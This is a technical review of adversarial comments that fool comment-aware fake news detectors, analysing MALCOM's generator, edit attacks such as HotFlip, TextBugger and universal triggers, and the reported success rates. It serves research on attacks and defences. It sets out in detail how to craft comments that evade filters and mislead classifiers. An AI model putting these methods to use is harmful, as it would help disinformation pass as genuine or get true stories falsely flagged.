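# Adversarial text for comment threads: generating comments that fit their context, escape notice and mislead a classifier

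## Classifiers that read comments, and what an attacker can change

An adversarial comment is one posted in a thread to change the verdict of a classifier that reads the thread. Most research on such comments concerns fake news detection, in which a machine-learning model labels a news article as real or fake. Many detectors use only the article, but comment-aware detectors also use the comments under it, so anyone with an account on the platform can add to their input. Classifiers that judge a user account by its posts are similarly exposed. The attacker's comment has to mislead the classifier, fit the article, and get past filters and human readers.

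In *MALCOM*, Le, Wang and Lee (2020) published what they believed to be the first attack of this kind. The small neural networks they attacked are now outdated, but their statement of the problem is still relevant, and so is a difficulty in interpreting their results.

### Why detectors read comments

Writers of fake news set out to mislead, so the text of an article is a poor guide to its truth. Readers' comments sometimes supply information that the article lacks. *dEFEND* (Shu, Cui and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a story that the Obama administration had granted citizenship to 2,500 Iranians while negotiating the Iran deal. The comment that the detector ranked highest pointed out that a president cannot grant citizenship and that doing so would take an act of Congress. A model that used only the article would need to get this information from another source.

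Their measurements mostly support the idea. The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. On articles checked by the site PolitiFact, dEFEND reached an F1 of 0.928, against 0.860 for the best text-only model and 0.881 for a comments-only model. On celebrity news from the site GossipCop, dEFEND scored 0.755, against 0.672 for text only and 0.673 for comments only. But CSI, an older detector that also used both text and comments, scored 0.871 on PolitiFact, slightly below the comments-only model. Shu and colleagues also kept only articles with at least three comments, and many articles that a detector would have to classify in practice have fewer.

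*GCAN* (2020), which presents a detector for short posts, objects that models that read comments need many of them for every story. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains via LLM-Based Domain-Aware User Modeling* (2026) addresses this need by having a language model write comments in the role of simulated users. It compares 500 of these comments with 500 real ones for relevance to the news and fit with the user's profile. A detector is protected from comments posted by attackers to the extent that it relies on comments its owner generated instead of the real thread.

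### From thread to verdict

A thread can hold any number of comments, but a classifier's final layer requires an input of fixed size. Each design therefore has to compress the thread, and the compression method determines how an added comment can affect the classifier's output.

The simplest method is to turn each comment into a vector and take the average. If a thread has $n$ comments with mean $\bar c$, and an attacker adds $m$ comments with mean $\bar a$, the average moves by

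$$\frac{m}{n+m}\,(\bar a-\bar c).$$

When a classifier averages the comments under an article, adding four comments to an existing sixteen moves the average a fifth of the way towards the attacker's text. If the article has no comments, a single added comment determines the entire average.

A recurrent network instead processes the comments in order and updates an internal state after each one, so its output can depend on their order as well as their content. Researchers chose it because replies respond to earlier replies.

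Co-attention, the mechanism in dEFEND, weights comments and sentences against each other. Let the columns of a matrix $S$ be the article's $N$ sentences and the columns of $C$ the $T$ comments. The model first computes an affinity between every comment and every sentence,

$$F=\tanh(C^{\top}W_l S),$$

where $W_l$, like the other $W$ below, is a matrix of learned weights. It then builds one feature map for the sentences and one for the comments, and each map draws on the other side through $F$:

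$$H_s=\tanh\big(W_sS+(W_cC)F\big),\qquad H_c=\tanh\big(W_cC+(W_sS)F^{\top}\big).$$

A softmax turns each map into weights that sum to 1. The model takes a weighted sum of the sentences and another of the comments, joins the two, and computes the probabilities of "real" and "fake" from the result.

Because the comment weights sum to 1, any weight given to a new comment reduces the total weight of the others. The term $(W_cC)F$ runs over all the comments, so a new comment also changes the weight of each sentence in the article. An attacker can therefore influence which sentences count without editing the article.

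Part of the hope was that attention would learn to ignore hostile comments. *Fake News Detection through Graph Comment Advanced Learning* (2020) mentions the "water navy", a name for paid commenters, says that their comments should count for less, and uses co-attention to pick out comments related to the news. But an attacker can write related comments. The attention weights in the citizenship example are not very selective either. The thread had 148 comments, so an equal share would be about 0.0068, assuming the model processed them all. The useful objection got 0.0160, and a fragment that Shu and colleagues call unrelated got 0.0080, still more than an equal share.

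Later detectors also use co-attention, including *EMIF* (2024), which describes it as widely adopted. *Entity-Aware Dual Co-Attention Network for Fake News Detection* (2023) applies it only to the first $U$ sentences of the comments, where $U$ is a fixed limit. With such a limit, a late comment may never reach the classifier.

### Who controls which text

An article's publisher controls its title and body, so everyone else can only add comments to the thread. In Penn State's *Tricking fake news detectors with malicious user comments*, Thai Le, the lead researcher on MALCOM, stresses that "random accounts on social media" are enough for an attack, without access to the article.

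Le and colleagues put this formally. A classifier $f$ takes an article $x$ and its list of comments $C$. The attacker chooses a label $L^*$, writes a set of new comments $C^{adv}$ and appends them, aiming for

$$f(x,\;C\oplus C^{adv})=L^*,$$

where $\oplus$ means joining the lists. Nothing in $x$ changes, and neither does any comment already in $C$. The definition also asks that the new comments resemble real ones in style and stay relevant to the article, because a filter could otherwise delete them before the classifier ever saw them.

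When $L^*$ is "real", the attack is called promotion, and a fake article passes as genuine and stays up. When $L^*$ is "fake", the attack is called demotion, and it can get a true story flagged and damage its publisher. Le and colleagues illustrate demotion with an article that *The Guardian* posted on Twitter in June 2018. A recurrent classifier correctly labeled it real, then switched to "fake" after one comment was added, "he's a conservative from a few months ago". The comment doesn't call the article false or make an argument, and a human reader would probably scroll past it. The classifier was responding to a pattern in its training data.

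Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can calculate which changes to a comment will push the verdict the desired way. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows neither the parameters nor the design, so he trains his own substitute classifier, called a surrogate, writes comments that fool it, and hopes they also fool the target. Le and colleagues' black-box setting is harder than usual because the attacker cannot send test queries to the target, but easier in that the surrogate and target learn from the same training data. They justify the shared data by arguing that reliable labels for fake news are scarce and mostly public, so real training sets would overlap heavily. That seems plausible for 2020, but they list the assumption among their limitations, and a platform that labels its own data privately would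 not satisfy it.

### The MALCOM test bed

The experiments used two public datasets. GossipCop had 4,792 articles and 116,308 comments after cleaning, and PHEME, a collection of rumours and non-rumours about nine breaking news events, had 5,476 items and 52,612 comments. PHEME contains no article bodies, so Le and colleagues used titles instead. They kept only short comments in English and held back a tenth of each dataset for testing, roughly 480 and 550 articles. They left out PolitiFact, the dataset on which dEFEND had done best, because they considered it too small and too narrow in topic.

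They trained a comment generator against a recurrent surrogate, then tried its comments on five other classifiers, one of which had the same recurrent design as the surrogate. For each design, the table gives the clean F1, the row the paper labels "baseline", and the full generator's success rate at promotion.

| Target | What it does with the comments | Clean F1, GossipCop / PHEME | "Baseline", GossipCop / PHEME | Attacked, GossipCop / PHEME |
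|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent surrogate (white-box) | reads them in order | not listed separately | 0.416 / 0.533 | 0.981 / 0.966 |
| Recurrent network | reads them in order | 0.69 / 0.71 | 0.509 / 0.514 | 0.963 / 0.893 |
| Convolutional network | encodes each, then averages | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.499 / 0.498 | 0.941 / 0.893 |
| CSI, without its network features | reads them in order, ignores the article | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.516 / 0.606 | 0.911 / 0.888 |
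| TextCNN | averages, then encodes | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.548 / 0.537 | 0.876 / 0.889 |
| dEFEND | co-attention with the article | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.652 / 0.543 | 0.912 / 0.760 |

Even without an attack, the detectors were weak, and the best of them, dEFEND, misclassified nearly a quarter of the articles. The detectors used at most the first ten comments on each article, and the success rates in the table come from the case most favourable to the attacker, a newly published article with no comments yet.

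### Reading an attack success rate

In the baseline row, where nobody attacks, the attack success rate runs from 0.42 to 0.65. Despite its name, the rate therefore can't be the share of verdicts that an attack overturns, because that share would be zero without an attack.

Le and colleagues never define the baseline row, but their definition of the promotion rate gives a strong hint. They write that a promotion rate of 80% means the classifier answers "real" 80% of the time on the articles it should otherwise have classified correctly. Taken literally, those articles include real ones, which the classifier can label "real" without any attack. About three in five articles in both datasets are real, so a classifier that nobody attacked would score somewhere around one half, and most of the baseline figures are near that. Alternatively, the pool might contain only fake articles that the classifier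 recognises with their usual comments, in which case the baseline would count those it mislabels when the thread is empty. The paper does not settle which reading is right, but under either one the row appears to show how often the classifier answers "real" without an attack.

A further test supports the same conclusion. Variants of the generator without attack training scored 0.39 to 0.43 against the GossipCop surrogate, where the baseline is 0.42. One such variant scored 0.52 on PHEME, where the baseline is 0.53. Fluent comments that were not designed to mislead the classifier therefore left the score close to the baseline.

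A rate of 94% therefore has to be compared with a baseline of about one half. If the articles already counted in the baseline stay counted, the attack added only the difference between the two rates. A fair measure of its strength is that difference as a share of the articles outside the baseline, $(a-b)/(1-b)$, where $a$ is the attacked rate and $b$ is the baseline. This measure is 97% for the white-box surrogate on GossipCop, so the attack was close to total there. For dEFEND it is 75% on GossipCop and only 47% on PHEME, where the published 0.760 makes the attack look much stronger than it was.

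Some of the remaining effect doesn't require a generator. Copying a real comment unchanged from a related article with the label the attacker wants raised dEFEND's score on GossipCop from 0.652 to 0.802, while the full attack raised it to 0.912. The copied human comment therefore achieved more than half of the full attack's gain over the baseline.

*MALCOM*'s headline figures also need care, because the paper reports no demotion rate against a detector the attacker had not seen. Its abstract gives average rates of 94% for promotion and 93.5% for demotion across five detectors, and Penn State told the public that the system fooled five leading detectors more than 93% of the time. In the detailed results, promotion averages 97% against the white-box surrogate and 89% against the five black-box targets, compared with baselines of 47% and 54%. For demotion, Le and colleagues report only white-box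 rates, about 92% and 95%, which average 93.5%.

*CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2025) defines success more strictly, counting an attack only when it turns a correct verdict into a wrong one, in either direction. The success rate should then be zero with no malicious comments, but the paper reports 0.145, a milder version of the same puzzle, and 0.287 with three comments. The count may include mistakes the detector was already making, in which case the three comments added about 14 percentage points.

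They also report F1 before and after the attack, which is easier to interpret because it shows the starting score. On Weibo16, a Chinese dataset with 182 test articles, comments written by language models lowered dEFEND's F1 from 0.902 to 0.727. The F1 of Qwen2.5-32B, a general language model used as a detector, fell from 0.831 to 0.282.

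## Why attacks on titles and article bodies do not carry over to comments

Researchers were fooling text classifiers long before anyone tried it through comments, mostly with edit-based attacks. In these, the attacker takes a text that the classifier classifies correctly and changes a few characters or words until the classifier misclassifies it. An attacker who posts a new comment has no existing text to edit, so when Le and colleagues adapted three edit-based attacks to compare with their own generator, they had to supply each with a comment.

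### How edit-based attacks work

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) presents a white-box attack based on gradients. A classifier's loss $J$ measures how far its answer is from the correct label, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each part of the input. Suppose position $i$ in a text holds the character $a$, and the attacker considers putting $b$ there instead. The estimated change in loss is

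$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}},$$

where $x_i^{(b)}$ is an input that equals 1 if position $i$ holds $b$ and 0 otherwise. Running the classifier once forwards and once backwards gives this estimate for every possible swap, so the attacker doesn't need to test them one by one. To combine several swaps he uses beam search, which keeps a handful of the best partly edited versions at each step. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about Soweto's centenary moved a news classifier from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

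The same formula works for whole words, but swapping words can change what a text means. If the attacker turns "a good movie" into "a bad movie", the correct label changes along with the predicted one, so the classifier has made no mistake. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed swaps only between words with similar vectors and the same part of speech, and did not allow swaps of very common words. Under these rules they could attack only 41 film reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly.

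Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, relied more on misspelling. Many classifiers look up each word in a fixed dictionary and treat anything missing from it as "unknown", so a typo in an important word can hide that word from the classifier while a human still reads it easily. TextBugger has five edits: insert a space, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, replace a letter with a lookalike, or replace the word with a close neighbour. In a black-box attack, the attacker deletes words one at a time to see which ones the classifier's confidence depends on. He then tries all five edits on the most important word, keeps the most damaging, and moves on to the next word until the label flips. The edited text $x'$ has to satisfy

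$$f(x')=L^*\quad\text{and}\quad S(x,x')\ge\varepsilon,$$

where $L^*$ is the label the attacker wants, $S$ measures how similar the edited text is to the original $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold, which Li and colleagues set at 0.8.

On long film reviews, *TextBugger* reported 100% success against the sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft, with changes to 1.2% and 5.7% of the words, respectively. *ReinforceBug* (2021) found that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in tests that included emails and tweets. It disputes how well TextBugger keeps to its own limit and concludes that TextBugger's success rates are overestimates.

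A universal trigger is a single phrase that works on many inputs. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for the phrase $t$ that minimises the average loss for the wanted label over a whole collection of texts:

$$\arg\min_{t}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(L^*,\,f(t\oplus x))\big].$$

The search starts from a filler such as "the the the" and replaces one word at a time, using HotFlip's estimate averaged over a batch of texts. Adding the resulting phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" to the start of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The attacker needs a model's gradients to find the phrase, but anyone can use it afterwards.

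A trigger doesn't have to be gibberish. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that look natural to people, and Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, selected for grammar and fluency and got phrases like "irredeemably disgusting garbage". Their best triggers cut accuracy on positive reviews from 0.91 to as low as 0.04. There is good reason to discount that figure heavily if it stands alone, because these triggers contain sentiment words, which Wallace and colleagues had banned from theirs, and a favourable review that opens with an insult is no longer clearly favourable. In Arockiaraj and colleagues' own tests, "bad bad bad" alone cut accuracy to 0.38.

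Language models have made edits more fluent, but recent attacks still start from an existing text. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, a method in which a language model rephrases fragments of a text. A program then splits the rephrasings into small changes and combines them by beam search, querying the target classifier at most 50 times. Against a detector built on the language model BERT, TREPAT changed the verdict on 44% of fact-checking items, which are short, and on 18.5% of full news articles. An attack's overall score also rises with the altered text's similarity to the original in meaning and spelling.

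*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite whole articles in a different tone, which is meant to leave the facts unchanged. Making real news more negative and fake news more positive lowered the F1 of a detector built on the language model RoBERTa from 81.3 to 59.8 on PolitiFact and from 74.1 to 58.0 on GossipCop. An expert compared thirty rewritten articles with their originals and found no altered facts in the ten neutral versions. However, 30% of the negative versions did have altered facts, mostly because the model had changed quotations, so some of the articles labelled real in the attacked set may no longer have deserved that label.

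### Which assumptions fail in a thread

All these attacks except universal triggers require the attacker to control the text he is changing, but a commenter controls only his own comment. In TREPAT's test on rumours, the items are Twitter threads averaging 320 words. The method treats each thread as one text, so it can reword any post, including those the attacker did not write. It also discards any change that only adds or only deletes words, because such changes often distort the meaning, yet adding text is the only change a real commenter can make to a thread.

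The attacks also assume that the text can still change. A commenter can revise a draft as often as he likes before posting it, but TextBugger and TREPAT also need the target's confidence score for each version. If a platform's classifier judges only posted comments, each failed version becomes a public comment and part of the input for the next attempt, and dozens of near-identical comments would be conspicuous. Przybyła and colleagues set their limit of 50 queries with estimated daily posting limits of 10 to 100 in mind. They also acknowledge that a platform would normally reveal only whether it had accepted a post, whereas TREPAT needs a numerical score. Le and colleagues avoid the problem by running the whole search on a surrogate.

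The most important difference is that a new comment has no original text, and the condition $S(x,x')\ge\varepsilon$ compares an edited text with its original. Treating the whole thread as the original doesn't help. A ten-word comment added to a 320-word thread makes up only about 3% of the result, so advertising or nonsense would pass a test of overall similarity nearly as easily as a sensible reply.

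The condition had two purposes, and comments affect them differently. It kept the correct label fixed, so that a changed verdict really was an error. A comment can't make a fake article true, so the attacker gets this for free and may write whatever he wants. The condition also kept the edited text from looking strange, and here a commenter still needs a constraint, but of another kind. In the same notation, it would be something like

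$$R(c\mid x,\,C,\,h)\ge\rho,$$

where $R$ measures how well the new comment $c$ fits the article $x$, the existing comments $C$ and the account's posting history $h$, and $\rho$ is the lowest acceptable fit. This is harder to measure than similarity, because a great many different comments could suit the same article and there is no single text to compare them with. Le and colleagues ask for relevance to the article and a realistic style, which covers part of $R$ but leaves out the account's history.

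Finally, edit-based attacks are calculated for a complete input. HotFlip's gradients and TextBugger's word rankings apply to one particular text, and later comments from other people change that text. Le and colleagues describe the older methods as designed for "static features" for this reason. Universal triggers should be least affected, because the search already averages over many inputs. Wallace and colleagues call their triggers "context-independent" and count this as an advantage for analysing models. A commenter can use such a phrase without studying the thread, but a phrase chosen to work under every article may not suit any of them, and a moderator who has noticed it once can search for it everywhere.

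### CopyCat and the Zellweger example

Le and colleagues had the older attacks edit the copied human comments that had some success against dEFEND. The copying method, CopyCat, searches the training data for an article that is similar to the target and has the label the attacker wants, then copies one of that article's comments at random. To make a fake celebrity story pass as real, for instance, the attacker would copy a comment on a similar celebrity story labeled real. The comment is fluent because a person wrote it, and it may contain patterns the classifier has learned to associate with real news.

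The paper shows all the methods on an article titled "why hollywood won't cast renee zellweger anymore":

| Method | Comment | What the method did |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCat | her dad gave her a great smile | copied it from another article |
| HotFlip | her dad got her a great smile | replaced "gave" |
| TextBugger | her dad ga ve her a great smile | split "gave" with a space |
| Universal trigger | edit season edit her dad gave her a great smile | put a phrase in front |
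| MALCOM | why do we need to ruin this season | generated a whole comment |

The copied comment sounds like something people write under celebrity news, but it has nothing to do with casting. HotFlip's version is just as fluent but means something slightly different, since the father now seems to have bought the smile. That change would matter in an attack on an article, but not here, because nobody reading the Zellweger thread has seen the original comment. Staying close to the original only keeps the new comment irrelevant. TextBugger's version is also irrelevant and has a visible typo.

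Le and colleagues tried to make the trigger more relevant by restricting the search to about thirty words typical of the article's topic, so it is no longer quite universal. The resulting trigger is still a meaningless string of words, but it raised the average topic coherence score on GossipCop from 0.585 for copied comments to 0.725, while HotFlip and TextBugger lowered it slightly. A comment can evidently score well on a measure based on topic words by including them, even when they make no sense together. MALCOM's comment reads naturally, but it too seems better suited to a television series than to an actress's film career.

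### How well the adapted attacks worked

The table shows Le and colleagues' promotion rates, averaged over GossipCop and PHEME, for the recurrent surrogate and the five unseen detectors. As before, every article started without comments.

| Comment added | Surrogate (white-box) | Unseen detectors (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| "Baseline" | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| CopyCat, unedited | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| CopyCat + HotFlip | 0.88 | 0.82 |
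| CopyCat + TextBugger | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| CopyCat + universal trigger | 0.94 | 0.77 |

Universal triggers did best on the surrogate but worst of the edited attacks on unseen detectors, dropping from 94% to 77%. As a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the trigger's effect fell from 89% to 50%. In two of the ten black-box tests, adding the trigger made the attack less effective. Against TextCNN on GossipCop, for example, the copied comment scored 0.774 alone and 0.745 with the trigger in front. Restricting triggers to topic words may explain part of this weakness, because it left the search fewer phrases to choose from, but the paper has no unrestricted version for comparison.

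The unedited row matters more for judging what carried over. CopyCat uses no gradients, so the difference between its two columns comes from the classifiers themselves, not from the attacker's access to them. On unseen detectors, the copied comment alone raised the rate by 19 points over the baseline. HotFlip then added 8 points, TextBugger 6 and the trigger 4. On the surrogate, the copied comment added 17 points and the edits another 22 to 30. The edits were therefore largely tuned to the surrogate, and most of the increase on other detectors came from copying an ordinary human comment from an article with the right label.

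Le and colleagues report that the edit-based attacks succeed 89% of the time on average when they start from a CopyCat comment, 78% when they start from a comment already in the thread, and 75% when they start from the article's title. The order makes sense, because a comment from under a fake article may carry patterns that push the classifier towards "fake", which the edits then have to overcome. The size of the gap is less certain. The paper describes the 89% as an average over white-box and black-box attacks, but in its detailed results the three attacks average 89% on the surrogate, 79% on unseen detectors and about 81% over all the classifiers. If the other two figures do include the black-box tests, CopyCat's advantage over an existing comment could be as small as three points.

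Much of the older work is still useful for attacks through comments. Small changes chosen with a surrogate's gradients raised success against detectors the attacker had never queried, and HotFlip succeeded 82% of the time against them by replacing only one word. Le and colleagues also point out that readers tolerate slang and bad spelling in comments that would look odd in a headline. However, the success rates above assume that every comment reaches the classifier, and HotFlip and TextBugger lose most of their effect once a filter removes misspelled and off-topic comments.

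## Training a generator to write adversarial comments

HotFlip, TextBugger and universal triggers all start from a human comment. Le and colleagues instead proposed MALCOM, which trains a neural network called a generator to write a whole comment for any article it receives. After training the generator on a surrogate, the attacker can produce comments for new articles without calculating more gradients or querying the target.

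Training minimises the sum of four losses:

$$\mathcal L_G=\mathcal L_{\text{real}}+\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\mathcal L_{\text{style}}+\mathcal L_{\text{topic}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{real}}$ is low when the generator assigns high probability to comments that people actually wrote, and $\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the surrogate assigns the label the attacker wants. $\mathcal L_{\text{style}}$ falls as generated comments become harder to tell from real ones, and $\mathcal L_{\text{topic}}$ falls as they become more like article titles. All four losses have the same weight.

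### Learning from real comments

The generator writes one word at a time. For a comment $c$ made of the words $c_1,\dots,c_T$,

$$p(c\mid x,z)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(c_t\mid c_1,\dots,c_{t-1},x,z).$$

The probability of each word depends on the previous words, the article $x$, and a list of random numbers $z$. A different $z$ gives a different comment for the same article.

Le and colleagues based the network on RelGAN, an existing design for generating text. RelGAN keeps a table of memory slots and updates it after each word. According to *Adversarial System Variant Approximation to Quantify Process Model Generalization* (2020), each row of the table holds a separate piece of information, and the network learns how the rows interact. *A survey on text generation using generative adversarial networks* (2022) reports that this memory captures connections between distant words. Such connections probably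 mattered less here because the comments were at most 20 words long.

Before any attack training, the generator learns from real comments by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{real}}=-\sum_i\log p(c_i\mid x_i),$$

where $c_i$ is a comment that somebody posted under article $x_i$. At each step the program supplies the real preceding words, even where the generator would have chosen others, a practice called teacher forcing. In an example run on the code page that Le and colleagues published, the loss fell from 7.89 to 3.10 in fifty rounds. If that is the usual average per word, the typical probability of the correct next word rose from about 1 in 2,700 to 1 in 22.

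### Passing the classifier's gradient through words

The attack loss uses the surrogate's output $f$, its probability that the article is fake. If $c_i^*$ is the generated comment and $C_i$ the existing ones, the loss for promotion is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\big(1-f(x_i,\,C_i\oplus c_i^*)\big).$$

An article that the surrogate still gives a 90% probability of being fake contributes 2.30 to the sum. If a better comment lowers the probability to 10%, the contribution falls to 0.11. For demotion, $\log f$ replaces $\log(1-f)$. The generator does not take the target label as input, so an attacker who wants both promotion and demotion apparently has to train two generators.

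To improve the generator, the program needs to know how the loss changes with the generator's parameters $\theta_G$. The chain rule splits this into three factors:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial\theta_G}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial c^*}\cdot\frac{\partial c^*}{\partial\theta_G}.$$

HotFlip also calculates how a classifier's loss responds to changes in the text, but uses the result to pick one swap in one text. MALCOM extends the calculation to the generator's weights, so training on one article also affects the comments the generator writes for others.

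The last factor causes a problem because a comment consists of discrete words. A small change in the generator's probabilities usually leaves the chosen word unchanged and occasionally replaces it with a different one. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the word changes.

MALCOM gets round this with the Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, introduced for choices of this kind. It starts from an exact way of sampling. Suppose the generator gives word $i$ the probability $\pi_i$. The program draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each word, computes $g_i=-\log(-\log u_i)$, and picks the word with the highest $\log\pi_i+g_i$. This selects each word with exactly its probability $\pi_i$, and all the randomness is now in $g_i$, which doesn't depend on the generator. Picking the highest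 score is still a jump, so Jang and colleagues replaced it with a softmax:

$$y_i=\frac{\exp\big((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

The result is a blend of all the words, with weights $y_i$ that change smoothly with the probabilities. A lower temperature $\tau$ puts more of the weight on the word with the highest score. For example, suppose three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random draws $g_i$ are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. The second word has the highest score. At $\tau=1$ the weights are 0.36, 0.54 and 0.10, and at $\tau=0.1$ they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0.

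A low temperature makes the blend more like a real word, but the gradients then vary more from sample to sample. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training. They trained on blends and switched to single choices for evaluation. An attacker also has to switch, because a posted comment can't contain a blend that is 54% one word and 36% another. The surrogate's gradients are therefore computed on inputs slightly different from the final text. The technique is still in use, for example in *Moment Matters* (2026), which applies it to yes-or-no choices when learning which variables cause which.

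A comment doesn't have to make sense to lower the attack loss. The code page shows one generated after only 100 training steps, for a true report that police had told people to stay away from Parliament Hill in Ottawa. The comment is almost entirely the word "goodness" repeated. It still changed the classifier's prediction from real to fake, although the thread already had ten comments. Le and colleagues note that the output improves as training converges. They also found that a generator trained only to attack eventually repeats a few words, a failure known as mode collapse.

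### The style discriminator

To keep the comments realistic, Le and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator $D$, alongside the generator. Its task is to separate real comments from generated ones, and the generator's task is to make that difficult. They use a version from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018), which compares a real comment $c$ with a generated one $c^*$ instead of judging each alone:

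$$\mathcal L_D=-\mathbb E\log\sigma\big(D(c)-D(c^*)\big),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{style}}=-\mathbb E\log\sigma\big(D(c^*)-D(c)\big).$$

Here $D$ gives a realism score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the real comment scores 2 points higher than the generated one, the discriminator's loss is 0.13 and the generator's is 2.13. The generator can lower its loss by raising its comment's score relative to the real comment's.

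The MALCOM paper prints these two losses the other way round, which works only if a high $D$ means that a comment looks artificial. Since $D$ is just a score, reversing its sign turns one version into the other, and the training is the same either way.

The discriminator receives the comment without the article, so it would give a realistic comment such as "What a lovely dress" the same score under a report on a royal wedding as under one on a shooting. Another part of the system has to make the comments relevant to the article.

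### What ties a comment to its article

Le and colleagues use $\mathcal L_{\text{topic}}$, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between article titles and generated comments, to keep the comments on topic. They chose titles over full articles because titles are shorter, summarise the content, and influence social media users more than the articles do.

MMD is a distance between two collections. A function called a kernel, $k$, measures how similar two texts are, and in doing so implicitly places each text at a point in a space with many dimensions. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) defines the squared MMD as the squared distance between the average positions of the two collections. For titles $t$ and comments $c$, it expands to

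$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(t,t')+\mathbb E\,k(c,c')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(t,c),$$

that is, the average similarity among titles, plus the average among comments, minus twice the average between titles and comments. When researchers estimate MMD from samples, the last average covers every possible pairing of a title with a comment, as the formula in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) shows.

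The term therefore doesn't measure whether a comment is under the right article. Suppose the generator writes a suitable comment for the wedding and another for the shooting. If they were swapped, neither would fit, but the MMD would stay the same because the two collections wouldn't have changed. Le and colleagues describe the term as reducing a "mutual information gap" between comments and titles. Mutual information measures how much one can learn about a comment from its article, and shuffling the comments would destroy it without changing the MMD.

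The paper's formula is a little ambiguous. Its subscripts draw the title and comment in the last average from the same article, which would reward a match. But the paper takes the square root of the whole expression, which could be negative under that reading. In the best possible case, where every comment repeated its own title, both averages involving comments would be 1, and the average similarity between different titles would be some number $m$ below 1. The total would be $m+1-2=m-1$, which has no real square root. Ordinary MMD never has this problem, and it also fits the paper's description of comparing two distributions. The code page mentions a "topic discriminator" that the paper leaves out. If it compares each comment with its own title, the released program links the two in a way that the published formula does not.

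Minimising MMD also has the side effect of pulling the generator towards writing headlines, because MMD reaches zero when the comments as a group look like titles. The style discriminator pulls it towards writing comments instead. These two aims overlap in the Parliament Hill thread, where four of the ten real comments repeat the headline almost word for word. They may overlap less in threads about celebrity gossip.

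Two other parts of MALCOM do connect a comment to its own article. One is the pre-training, in which the generator receives each real comment together with its article. The paper is inconsistent about how long this training continues. The sum of losses includes $\mathcal L_{\text{real}}$, but the step-by-step algorithm uses it only at the start, in which case later attack training could weaken what the generator learned about relevance.

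The other connection comes after training, when the attacker generates several comments for each article from different random numbers $z$ and keeps the one whose topics best match the title. If each candidate had a 30% chance of being on topic, five independent candidates would include at least one on-topic comment 83% of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates used. The attacker also doesn't check which candidate is most likely to fool the surrogate.

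### A coherence formula that runs backwards

To rank the candidates, Le and colleagues use topic coherence, the score they also use to evaluate the finished comments. It relies on latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a model that describes a text by its proportions of $k$ topics. The printed formula is

$$T_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(\mathrm{LDA}_k(x_i),\,\mathrm{LDA}_k(c_i)\big)\Big].$$

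The formula gives 0 when two topic mixtures are identical (cosine 1) and 1 when they have no topic in common (cosine 0). Yet according to the paper, a larger score means a more coherent comment.

The results agree with the text but not with the formula. Adding topic words to copied comments raised their score on GossipCop, while the printed formula should have lowered it. A likely explanation is that "cos" means cosine distance, as it does in some software libraries. One minus that distance is cosine similarity, which would make the formula agree with the text and the results.

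MALCOM has an advantage because it selects comments by the same score used to evaluate them. Its full version scores 0.730 on GossipCop, against 0.585 for CopyCat, which copies human comments. But MALCOM keeps its highest-scoring candidate, while CopyCat takes a random comment from a similar article. Some of the difference must come from this selection, and the paper has no test in which both methods choose from the same number of candidates.

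### Success against known and unseen classifiers

The table compares the full generator's promotion rates with those of a version trained without the discriminator and the MMD term, which Le and colleagues together call the style module.

| Target | Full generator, GossipCop / PHEME | Without the style module, GossipCop / PHEME |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent surrogate (white-box) | 0.981 / 0.966 | 0.986 / 1.000 |
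| Recurrent network | 0.963 / 0.893 | 0.973 / 0.959 |
| Convolutional network | 0.941 / 0.893 | 0.939 / 0.965 |
| CSI, without its network features | 0.911 / 0.888 | 0.875 / 0.880 |
| TextCNN | 0.876 / 0.889 | 0.888 / 0.963 |
| dEFEND | 0.912 / 0.760 | 0.930 / 0.865 |

The attack depends partly on the surrogate's particular parameters. On PHEME, success was 7 points lower against the unseen recurrent network, which has the same design and training data as the surrogate. Success on PHEME was not much lower than this against the other designs, except for dEFEND, which uses co-attention to weigh comments against the article. On GossipCop, though, dEFEND was no harder to fool than CSI, which ignores the article, so co-attention doesn't reliably protect a classifier.

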